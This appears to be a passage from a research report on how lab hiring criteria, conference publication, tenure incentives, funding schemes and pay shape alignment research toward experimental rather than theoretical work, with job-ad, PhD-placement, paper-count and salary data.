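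Conceptual thinking is still part of the job. Farquhar and Shah say that, as far as they can tell from outside, conceptual arguments about future systems drive their research more than they drive safety research at Anthropic or OpenAI. They expect that much of the work on current models will not carry over to the systems that pose serious risks. They admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some useful work on present models. So they want a conceptual researcher's judgement in someone who can also build things.

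Google DeepMind's academic requirements are lower for engineers. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, requires a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also need experience working with research teams and three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. Experience training large models is preferred but not required.

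DeepMind never required PhDs of engineers, so comparing this with the older advertisement for scientists doesn't show that it stopped caring about them. The change for scientists is smaller. In 2022 they could in principle do without a doctorate, though DeepMind doubted that any would. By 2025 it no longer expressed that doubt. The increase in demand for engineering skill is clearer. In 2022 DeepMind was willing to trade skills off against each other, so a scientist with a strong research record could be a weaker programmer, and a cognitive scientist needed no machine learning. Now every researcher has to be a reasonably good engineer, although coding agents may have made that easier.

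### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic asks for even fewer credentials in its fellowship, a common way into the company's safety teams. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Fellows would spend six months working with Anthropic mentors, and each would aim to write a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic was as interested in newcomers with exceptional technical ability as in people who had already done safety research.

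By January 2026 the fellowship lasted four months. In its advertisement for the cohorts starting that May and July, Anthropic required applicants to be fluent in Python, free to work full-time and legally able to work in the US, the UK or Canada. It thought the programme would suit people with a strong technical background, for example in mathematics or physics, who were excited to move into "full-time empirical AI safety research". In its current call, Anthropic tells applicants they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, passed this on to its students in September and described strong Python as the main technical requirement.

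A mathematician can therefore get in, but she will spend her four months on an experimental project. Mentors propose ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. The areas include AI control, interpretability and model welfare, which is about whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. In one project, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained another model on those numbers. The second model picked up the preference, provided both had been built from the same base model. The resulting paper also includes a proof that helps explain the effect, so a mathematician would have been useful. But none of the listed areas would obviously suit a mathematician who wanted to prove theorems about idealised agents.

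Anthropic explains this emphasis in the January advertisement by saying that it views AI research as "an empirical science" with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. If Anthropic emphasises experiments because of this view, the emphasis isn't tilt. But the same programme also has tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, and Anthropic presumably wants people with these skills for its products too. Its stated view and its commercial needs are both reasons to recruit the same people, and we can't tell from the advertisement how much each matters.

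The fellowship has grown quickly, and the outcomes Anthropic reports have changed. In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. It now says that more than 200 people have taken part, over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join Anthropic full-time to work on safety.

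The apparent decline compares different measures. Some people turn down offers, so the share who join should be lower than the share who get an offer. Some fellows may also have written papers they haven't yet published, especially if their cohort finished recently. A larger programme may have taken in weaker fellows or have fewer jobs to give them, but these figures don't establish either.

If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be 70 people, or somewhat fewer if the 200 include people still on the programme. That is a lot for one company, given that McAleese put Anthropic's entire interpretability staff at 40 in 2025. The fellowship also lets Anthropic watch a candidate run experiments for four months before deciding whether to make an offer. MATS's interviewees trusted this kind of direct experience of a candidate most. Theorists have no comparable way to show Anthropic how good they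 are at theory.

Anthropic could truthfully say that its fellows programme requires no PhD even if applicants with PhDs were much more likely to get in. Kidd estimates that the programme takes perhaps 2% of applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for 20 places and 200 of them have PhDs. If 10 applicants with PhDs and 10 without are accepted, a PhD holder was four times as likely to get in as anyone else.

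### OpenAI, from Superalignment to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and it was unusually direct about whom it wanted to hire. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem". They thought great machine-learning experts would be critical to solving it, even those who had never worked on alignment, and they told anyone successful in machine learning that this was the time to switch.

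The invitation followed from OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing to run many copies of it. The team would use AI systems to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that its tests caught them. All of this takes people who can train and test large models, and there is little need for mathematicians without those skills.

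The main question is whether the plan was right. Sutskever and Leike argued that many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, that researchers had increasingly useful measures of progress, and that they could study many of the problems on existing models. These are good reasons to expect experiments to produce results, but weaker reasons to expect the results to hold for a system much smarter than its testers. OpenAI accepted in a footnote that favourable assumptions about how models generalise could break down. Someone who thought nobody had yet stated the problem properly would have wanted more theorists before OpenAI recruited many engineers. But OpenAI's stated view of the problem did support its hiring.

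The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic, which listed him among the potential mentors for its 2026 fellows.

OpenAI kept hiring for alignment work without the team, and at least six of its research posts from 2026 are relevant. *Researcher, Alignment* is the most general. A *Researcher, Alignment Science* would train models to follow instructions and report their own mistakes. A *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* would study when a model's written reasoning is clear enough for others to supervise the model by reading it. A *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* would build systems that monitor AI agents at work. A *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would turn agents' real failures into training material, and a *Researcher, Misalignment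 Research* would demonstrate how a model could go badly wrong.

| Post | Degree | Experience and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience | Strong engineering, particularly of large machine-learning systems |
| Alignment Science | None named | Hands-on work with large models; a strong record in, for example, programming or mathematics contests |
| CoT Monitorability | None named | Hands-on work with large models; depth in alignment, interpretability or a related field |
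| Alignment Oversight | None named | Hands-on work with large models; experience of reinforcement learning, evaluation or similar research |
| Agent Safety | None named | Strong machine-learning or research engineering, or quantitative or applied model research |
| Misalignment Research | PhD, master's or equivalent, but optional | Four or more years in AI red-teaming, security or a related field; a strong research record |

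Only one of the six posts calls for a PhD or its equivalent, but all are for people who can do technical work on models. A record in mathematics contests counts for the Alignment Science post, but alongside experience of training, evaluating or debugging models. For the Agent Safety post, OpenAI welcomes good machine-learning engineers who haven't worked on safety before, including those who have only recently realised that it matters. Sutskever and Leike made much the same appeal in 2023. An alignment theorist with no engineering background would have little to offer for the Agent Safety post.

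In the general post, OpenAI also says that its alignment team focuses on "risks that we can quantify" and on places where its efforts can make a tangible difference. This is sensible for anyone who has to show that a method works, but it favours experimenters, even though a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure may be just as serious. If OpenAI chose its problems by this rule alone, it would need few people to work on risks that still lack a clear definition.

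OpenAI (2026) seeks a slightly broader range of applicants for its Safety Fellowship, which was announced in April and began in September. It prioritizes research ability, technical judgement and execution over particular credentials, and welcomes applicants from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction. It is "especially interested" in empirically grounded work and expects each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The rules don't exclude conceptual researchers, who could write a paper, but their proposals would start at a disadvantage.

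### Where new AI PhDs go

If labs drew heavily on machine-learning PhD programmes, the effect might show up in what graduates do next. The latest figures don't show an increasing drain from universities, at least among new graduates, though Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported fears that the companies' hiring would drain universities of researchers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, in which 288 new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2024, 145 in academia and 9 in government. Industry hired 65% of these 442 graduates, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. A chart in the same report gives 62.75%, because it also counts graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

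The report's highlights contain a conflicting claim that industry's share has stayed flat since 2022. The claim also appears in the website summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). It was the number of graduates going into industry that stayed nearly flat, at 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024. The number going into academia rose from 79 to 145, so industry's share fell by about 12 percentage points.

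The Computing Research Association, which runs the survey, has more recent data for computing PhDs as a whole. Industry hired 61.4% of those with known jobs in 2025, compared with 60.4% in 2020. These figures come from 63 departments that reported every year. They cover all of computer science, computer engineering and information science, so they don't show whether the fall among AI PhDs has continued.

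Industry is the usual destination, but that includes banks, chip makers and start-ups as well as frontier labs, and the survey doesn't count alignment jobs separately. If one in 20 of the 288 graduates joined an alignment team, that would be about 14 people a year. Anthropic alone has apparently hired several times that number from its fellowship in less than two years. The comparison is rough, because some fellows have PhDs and many researchers finished theirs years ago or in other countries. Still, new AI PhDs may not be the main source of alignment staff, even if AI companies are their main employers.

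### Degrees, skills and the people labs hire

The claim that labs recruit from machine-learning PhD programmes is at best half supported. OpenAI sought established machine-learning experts in 2023, and it still asks for a PhD or equivalent in its general alignment post. But candidates can apply to most of the advertised posts without a PhD, and Anthropic makes a point of telling them so. The evidence that labs have relaxed their PhD requirements over time is weaker. DeepMind's calls for applicants suggest a modest change. Anthropic's fellowship never seems to have required a PhD, and OpenAI named no degree in its 2023 announcement, so neither lab has a stricter earlier requirement to compare with its newer posts.

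The evidence that labs screen for experimental skill is much stronger. Nearly every recent advertisement lists it in some form, whether as Python, engineering or hands-on work with large models, and DeepMind and Anthropic both test technical ability during selection. Replacing a degree requirement with a skill test can hurt theorists. A doctorate in mathematics met the one firm requirement in DeepMind's older advertisement for scientists, but it doesn't make a theorist a skilled engineer, so in 2026 a self-taught programmer with no degree may have a better chance of being hired.

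Advertisements are weak evidence about who gets hired, though. Employers describe the person they would like and then choose from the people who apply. OpenAI presents most of its requirements as signs that someone might do well in the job, and Anthropic urged people to apply to its 2026 cohorts even if they didn't meet every qualification. Managers also copy from each other. Three of OpenAI's six posts contain the same line about experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, so that line shouldn't be counted as three independent signs of what its managers want. Some staff also join alignment teams without answering an advertisement for alignment work. OpenAI's Superalignment team started with researchers and engineers from elsewhere in the company.

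None of the three labs breaks down its alignment staff by degree or subject in these advertisements, but several people working on alignment at the labs don't have a typical machine-learning PhD. Anthropic says that its successful fellows have included physicists and mathematicians. Among the mentors it listed for 2026, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has a doctorate in biophysics and Samuel Marks has one in pure mathematics. Leike's doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, much of it about idealised agents that nobody could build. Nanda studied mathematics and runs an interpretability team at DeepMind without a PhD.

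These people show that labs will hire from outside machine learning, but most of them now do experimental work. Marks had moved into interpretability as a postdoctoral researcher before he joined Anthropic, so the company didn't have to hire him on the strength of his number theory alone. Leike finished his doctorate in 2016, before large language models existed, and his route may not be open to someone starting today.

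A better counter-example is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis on ethics and later shaped the character that Anthropic trains into its Claude models. Her work depends on judgements about how an AI system should behave, which no coding test would measure. But she also works with the people who train the models, and can see within days how a change she suggests affects what a model does. A philosopher whose ideas concern systems that don't exist yet would find it harder to show a lab that those ideas work.

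## Conference papers, tenure and promotion

A theorist who can't show a frontier lab that her ideas work might do better at a university, where she can write proofs without first learning to train a large model. But machine-learning departments rely heavily on published papers when deciding whom to hire and keep, so her prospects there depend on which papers count and how long she takes to write one.

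### Why three conferences matter so much

Researchers in most sciences publish their best work in journals, but machine-learning researchers usually send theirs to one of three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit complete papers, several reviewers assess each one, and the conferences accept 20 to 30% of them. Authors usually get a decision within a few months, while a journal can take a year or more. In 1999, the Computing Research Association told universities that computer scientists who run experiments prefer conferences to journals, partly because conferences are faster, and that tenure committees should take this preference into account.

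Tenure is a permanent post, which American universities typically grant or refuse after about six years. Some of the people who decide come from other departments and can't judge a machine-learning paper themselves. If a selective conference accepted it, they know that specialist reviewers preferred it to most other submissions. Committees also ask outside experts for letters, so one famous paper can help a candidate more than ten forgettable ones. Letters are less help to someone applying for a first job, because a department with hundreds of applicants has to shorten the list before anyone reads much, and it can count conference papers quickly. *A manifesto for reproducible science*, a 2017 paper about science in general, describes publication as the "currency" of academic life because it improves a researcher's chances of employment, funding, promotion and tenure.

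NeurIPS asks its reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. To judge quality, they check whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support the paper's claims. ICLR tells reviewers that new theoretical knowledge is valuable and that a paper needn't beat the best existing results. A paper that proves a good theorem can meet these standards, and all three conferences publish proofs every year.

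Conceptual work fits machine-learning conferences less well, because an essay may give reviewers neither a theorem nor an experiment to check. Reviewers also have to review several papers in a few weeks, and they can assess a paper faster if it compares a new method with older ones on a test they already know. ICML opened a separate track in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Conceptual researchers can publish in these tracks, though a tenure committee may not value a position paper as highly as an ordinary one.

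### What the conferences have published on safety

In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify, from titles and abstracts alone, all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML had accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model sorted the papers into four classes (AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities), then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

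It counted 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS had not yet held its 2026 conference. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier count, covers a much larger collection of academic articles up to the end of 2023. It also shows fast growth from a tiny share of AI research, with an especially big jump in 2023. The biggest proportional jump at the conferences came a year later, which makes sense if researchers often finish a paper in one year and present it in the next.

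A young academic can now work on safety without leaving mainstream machine learning, but some safety topics are much better represented there than others.

| Topic | Papers | Share of 2,328 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 12% |
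| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
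| Everything else | 39 | 2% |

Control and model organisms are both heavily experimental, but they have even fewer papers than agent foundations, which has 27. If the conferences simply favoured experiments over theory, these two topics should be well represented, so the low count for agent foundations doesn't show that reviewers dislike theory.

These two topics may have few papers because they are new. Both became named agendas only in 2023, while people have worked on agent foundations since before the first of these conferences in 2019. The language model also had to choose one topic for each paper, and a paper about a model trained to deceive could reasonably go under scheming and deception. And many of the people who work on control don't need conference papers, because someone with a job at a lab or a nonprofit can put results on a website instead. Arb Research listed 22 outputs on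 control from about one year, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years.

Most of the large topics were also ones that academics were already working on. Adversarial robustness was the biggest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A doctoral student who picks either one will find standard methods to compare hers with and plenty of reviewers who know the problem. If she picks control or agent foundations, she may have to spend two pages explaining why the problem exists. So the conferences may favour familiar topics, whether experimental or theoretical. That would still put agent foundations at a disadvantage, but it would also disadvantage experimenters with unusual questions.

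Agent-foundations groups had 1.3% of the field's staff in McAleese's census, and the topic has 1.2% of the safety papers. Interpretability had 20% of the staff and has 28% of the papers. Agent foundations' two shares are nearly equal, whereas we might expect its share of the papers to be well below its share of the staff if the conferences were shutting it out. But this comparison is weak, because most of the papers come from people whom McAleese didn't count.

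The classifiers also searched about 2,300 of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link for about 600 of them. They found links for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 (16%) of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. The search missed an estimated tenth of the affiliations, which would make little difference. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Many of these newcomers presumably need to satisfy an ordinary computer-science department, so they have good reason to choose a safety topic that reviewers know. If so, academic incentives have the most influence on the fastest-growing part of the field.

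The study's most important limitation here is its lack of data on rejected papers. If authors had submitted 100 papers on agent foundations and the conferences had accepted 27, the acceptance rate would be ordinary. If they had submitted 500, the rate would be about 5%, and theorists would have grounds for complaint. The published figures fit both cases. ICLR makes most of its rejected submissions public, so somebody could calculate acceptance rates by topic for at least that conference.

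The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. What counts as "safety" is also disputable. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe alignment research as split between work on catastrophic risks from advanced systems and work on present harms such as social bias. The classifiers put ethics and fairness in a separate class, so anyone who counts that work as alignment would get a larger total. They also didn't try to measure each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, because they found that language models judge this badly. As a result, a paper on a narrow way to fool an image classifier may count for as much as one on deception by a frontier model.

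### Other places to publish theory

The best-known alternative to conferences for theorists is the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post work and criticise each other's. It suits unfinished arguments because there is no acceptance decision, and the comments can be more thorough than a hurried conference review. An employer in the field may hire someone because of her posts there, but a university dean probably won't give them much weight.

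A researcher with proofs can submit them to conferences such as the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT). Both are respected, and a tenure committee in computer science will know them. But their reviewers want progress on mathematical questions about learning, so they suit some alignment theory much better than the rest. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning clearly fits, while a new definition of what it means for a system to have goals fits only if the researcher can also prove something about learning with it. Some agent foundations work fits better at TARK, a small conference on rationality and knowledge where MIRI's researchers presented work on reasoning under logical uncertainty in 2017.

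AAAI, a large general AI conference, has run a special track for alignment, where reviewers should need less persuading that the problem matters. But alignment has no long-established journal of its own, so a young mathematician who wants credit from people outside the field has to present her work as learning theory, game theory or another subject that already has reviewers. She may end up changing her question to suit those reviewers.

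### What happens to slow work

Even if reviewers are fair, a researcher whose projects take longer will publish less. Suppose two researchers have 150 weeks each, about the length of a three-year postdoctoral post. One runs experiments that take ten weeks each, and conferences accept 70% of her papers. The other does conceptual projects that take forty weeks each, and conferences accept 30% of hers. On average, the experimenter would have 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 papers accepted, and the conceptual researcher would have 3.75 × 0.3, or about 1.1.

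These numbers are invented, and a 70% acceptance rate is far above the 20 to 30% that the three conferences accept overall. The comparison still separates two causes of the experimenter's lead of about nine to one. Shorter projects contribute a factor of 4, and the higher acceptance rate contributes a factor of 2.3. If reviewers accepted 30% of both researchers' papers, the experimenter would still have 4.5 papers to the other's 1.1.

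Authors can also revise and resubmit rejected papers. If both researchers submit each paper up to three times, with the same odds each time, they publish about 14.6 and 2.5 papers, and the ratio falls to about six to one. But a conceptual researcher who finishes three projects and submits each one only once has a 34% chance (0.7³) of having no papers when she next needs a job, while the experimenter has practically no chance of that.

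Committees have to read the papers to judge whether one conceptual paper is worth nine experimental ones. Occasionally one is, and if the committee recognizes that, the difference in paper count doesn't matter.

Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job and not another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right to prefer a fixed wage, even when the test scores are accurate.

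The starting point is a job with one task. The employer pays the worker a share α of the measured value of her output. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, gives the best share as

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If r and c″ are both 1 and there is no noise, α is 1 and the worker gets the full value of what she adds. If σ² is 9, α falls to 0.1, because a larger share would mostly reward luck.

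Suppose a researcher divides her time between experiments, which her department can measure by counting papers, and conceptual work, which it can hardly measure at all. She finds an hour of either equally tiring, so if experiments earn her more per hour, she will do only experiments. To get both kinds of work, the department has to reward them equally. Its measure of conceptual work is too noisy to justify a strong reward, so it has to weaken the reward for experiments as well. If it can't measure conceptual work at all, it should pay her a fixed salary with no bonus for either. This works only if she would do some research without a bonus, as many academics would.

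The result applies to tenure because a department that counts papers rewards the measurable task. It would keep doing so even if its members came to believe conceptual work was more useful, unless they also found a way to measure that work. Counting papers is therefore one of the clearer ways career incentives could steer alignment research toward experiments, though nobody has measured how large the effect is.

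The model describes how someone already in a job divides her time, but departments also have to choose whom to hire, and one that ignores paper counts needs some other way to tell a slow theorist from an idle one. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a partial remedy, which is for an employer to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a second, with strong incentives only in the first. A university that had decided it wanted alignment theorists could follow this advice by creating a few posts for them and judging their work by expert opinion after five years.

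Tenure gives the holder something close to a fixed wage, but a critic on the blog Nintil points out that it covers only the salary, and in the United States only nine months of that. A tenured scientist still needs grants for equipment and assistants, and her students need papers to get jobs. This is easier on theorists, who can do a lot without equipment or assistants. A tenured theorist may therefore be freer than a tenured experimenter, though she has more trouble getting tenure.

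Counting papers can also make experimental research worse. According to *A manifesto for reproducible science*, researchers find it easier to publish new, positive and tidy results than replications or results with loose ends. In the simulations it describes, a scientist maximising her career success would spend most of her effort on novel findings and run small studies with a statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of only 10 to 40%. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* similarly criticises biomedicine for giving replication, data sharing and mentoring less weight than publications. Neither paper is about machine learning, but an alignment researcher who wants to spend ten weeks checking someone else's result on emergent misalignment faces the same problem, even though her work is also experimental.

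### Promotion and publication at the labs

No frontier lab appears to have published its criteria for promoting alignment researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab gives more credit for a paper, a product safeguard or a good argument that a planned method won't work. The best public evidence concerns Google DeepMind, which has made it harder for staff to publish.

DeepMind used to recruit people partly by offering them something like academic life. Sifted quotes a former employee as saying that staff would only be doing research and that "it wouldn't be about making money". In 2022 the company produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Stanford or Berkeley.

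In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this was changing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or give away commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company.

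A six-month delay in publication doesn't do much damage by itself. If the experimenter with 150 weeks could show nothing from the last 26, she would have about 8.7 papers on her CV instead of 10.5. A refusal is much worse, because she can never show that work to another employer.

DeepMind's restrictions could easily hurt experimenters more than theorists, because a way to make Gemini, Google's main language model, ignore its safety training exposes a weakness in a product, while a proof about idealised agents gives nothing away to a competitor. If only publishing mattered, the restrictions might even make theory more attractive. But if papers count for less inside the company, managers have to judge people by something else. Improvements to products are an obvious candidate, and theorists would probably do badly on that measure.

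The clearest first-hand account comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies security and privacy. He joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his PhD, and called it a dream job. Seven years later, after Google had merged Brain into DeepMind, he left because he no longer believed that DeepMind's leadership supported the kind of research he liked to do. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, but warned that outsiders might think he had been publishing without difficulty because they couldn't see what happened internally. Carlini is an experimenter with many papers, so his case shows that doing experiments doesn't protect a researcher whose results are inconvenient.

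One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 believed they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care most about research.

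They may be right, but the figures are poor evidence for it. The five current and former employees who explained the departures to Nolan cited large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep many of their training methods secret. Zeki doesn't report alignment staff separately, so its data can't show whether they left for the same reasons.

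DeepMind's safety researchers have continued to publish. The company's name is on 107 of the safety papers in the conference study, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Those totals cover eight years, though, and the published summary doesn't compare DeepMind's output before and after April 2025.

### Paying people to fail for longer

Funders could reduce the penalty for slow work by giving researchers more time and judging them less often. The best-known test of this idea comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists on two kinds of American funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) picks people, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects, reviews them sooner and is less forgiving when they fail.

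HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, so comparing them directly with other scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. They compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any constant difference in ability between the groups would cancel out.

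They estimated that HHMI's support raised a scientist's total publications by 39%, and publications among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more articles that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Their papers also used more novel keywords. This is what we would expect if people with secure funding took bigger risks.

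The critic on Nintil doubts that the effect is so large. The HHMI investigators already had, on average, 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group before their appointments, and they had 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. The statistical adjustments work only if the data include everything that HHMI's judges noticed, and the judges interviewed candidates in person. If the judges could spot someone about to do brilliant work, the study's estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of their selection to the funding.

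The critic also thinks the paper understates the length of NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues gave the typical length of the main NIH grant as three years, but fewer than a tenth of those grants now run for three years or less, and five years is usual. HHMI's first term was longer, its renewal rate was above 80%, and scientists who lost their funding got two more years to wind down. The median HHMI investigator had support for 16 years. Because the two schemes differ in so many ways, the study can't show whether the time, the freedom or the prestige mattered most.

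The study covered only life scientists, so it doesn't show that patient funding would produce more theory. An experimenter with seven years of secure funding might just run larger experiments. But the study does suggest that people attempt more unusual work when their funding would survive a failure, and a forty-week conceptual project with a 30% chance of publication is that kind of work.

Funders have an argument for the opposite policy. In a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which the critic discusses, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show little promise. The model assumes that the projects already exist and only need funding. In practice, researchers propose what they think a funder will support, so a mathematician who expects a review after six months will probably propose something she can finish before then.

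## Pay at frontier labs, nonprofits and universities

A mathematician with long-term funding at a university will still earn far less than an experimenter at a frontier lab. Pay could therefore draw people away from slow theoretical work even if no reviewer or hiring committee was biased against it. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the employers being compared. Some nonprofits advertise salaries close to the labs', and one of those nonprofits does mostly mathematics.

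### What alignment researchers earn

California requires most employers to state a salary range in job ads, so decent figures exist for labs and nonprofits around San Francisco. The ranges leave out equity (a share in the company's ownership), which can be worth more than the salary.

The lab posts below are for people who run experiments. They include Anthropic's March post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a Google DeepMind post for research engineers, and OpenAI's general alignment post. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, gives the same pay range in two advertisements, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and *Member of Technical Staff*. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* is mainly for theorists. Timaeus (2026) gives a single pay range for all its researchers and engineers. The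 stipend figure for Anthropic's fellows comes from Rumage (2026), *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

| Post | Advertised or typical pay | On top of that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |
| METR, research or evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | Retirement contributions |
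| Alignment Research Center | $150,000–$400,000 for most people | |
| Timaeus | $80,000–$200,000 | 30% more for contractors, in place of benefits |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week for four months | About $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs |
| New assistant professor of computer science, US | Roughly $120,000 for nine months | Two or three months' extra pay from grants |
| New postdoc, US | About $62,000 | |

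The university figures are only a guide. The postdoc figure is the 2025 starting annual salary on the National Institutes of Health scale, which many American universities follow, though computer scientists often earn more. An Anthropic fellow earns slightly more than that starting salary in four months.

METR's lowest salary is higher than Google DeepMind's highest. But a DeepMind engineer at the top of the range who got the full target bonus would make about $291,000, or $5,000 more than METR's minimum, and would also get publicly traded shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pay also varies between experimental jobs at the same lab. OpenAI advertises at least $380,000 for its agent-safety post and at least $250,000 for its oversight post.

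In a January interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that a junior engineer at a lab could expect around $350,000. He bet that mid-level and senior people on the labs' safety teams made over $1 million, but said he had no private data. He put research scientists at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that mostly does experiments, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, and thought FAR.AI might have raised its pay since. He also guessed that METR pays some staff more than $1 million, which is about twice the top of its advertised range, although in March METR was open to paying exceptional people much more than that range.

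According to Kidd, safety researchers at labs make no financial sacrifice compared with their colleagues. He said people do give up pay by working for a nonprofit, though not always, since the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds AI models, pays well. There is a little evidence that pay within labs is unequal. Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, a blog post by a company that sells job-listing data, gives an average of $507,500 for OpenAI's openings in new product development, which is more than the maximum for any of the three alignment openings. But the product team may have been advertising only for very senior people.

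Tax records suggest that many nonprofits paid less a few years ago. Kidd collected the salaries that American nonprofits in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) had to declare for 2019 to 2023. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000. Nonprofits only have to declare pay for their leaders and certain highly paid staff, so the typical employee probably earned less. Kidd also found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. He thought this was mainly because some had more money.

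### Meta's offers in 2025

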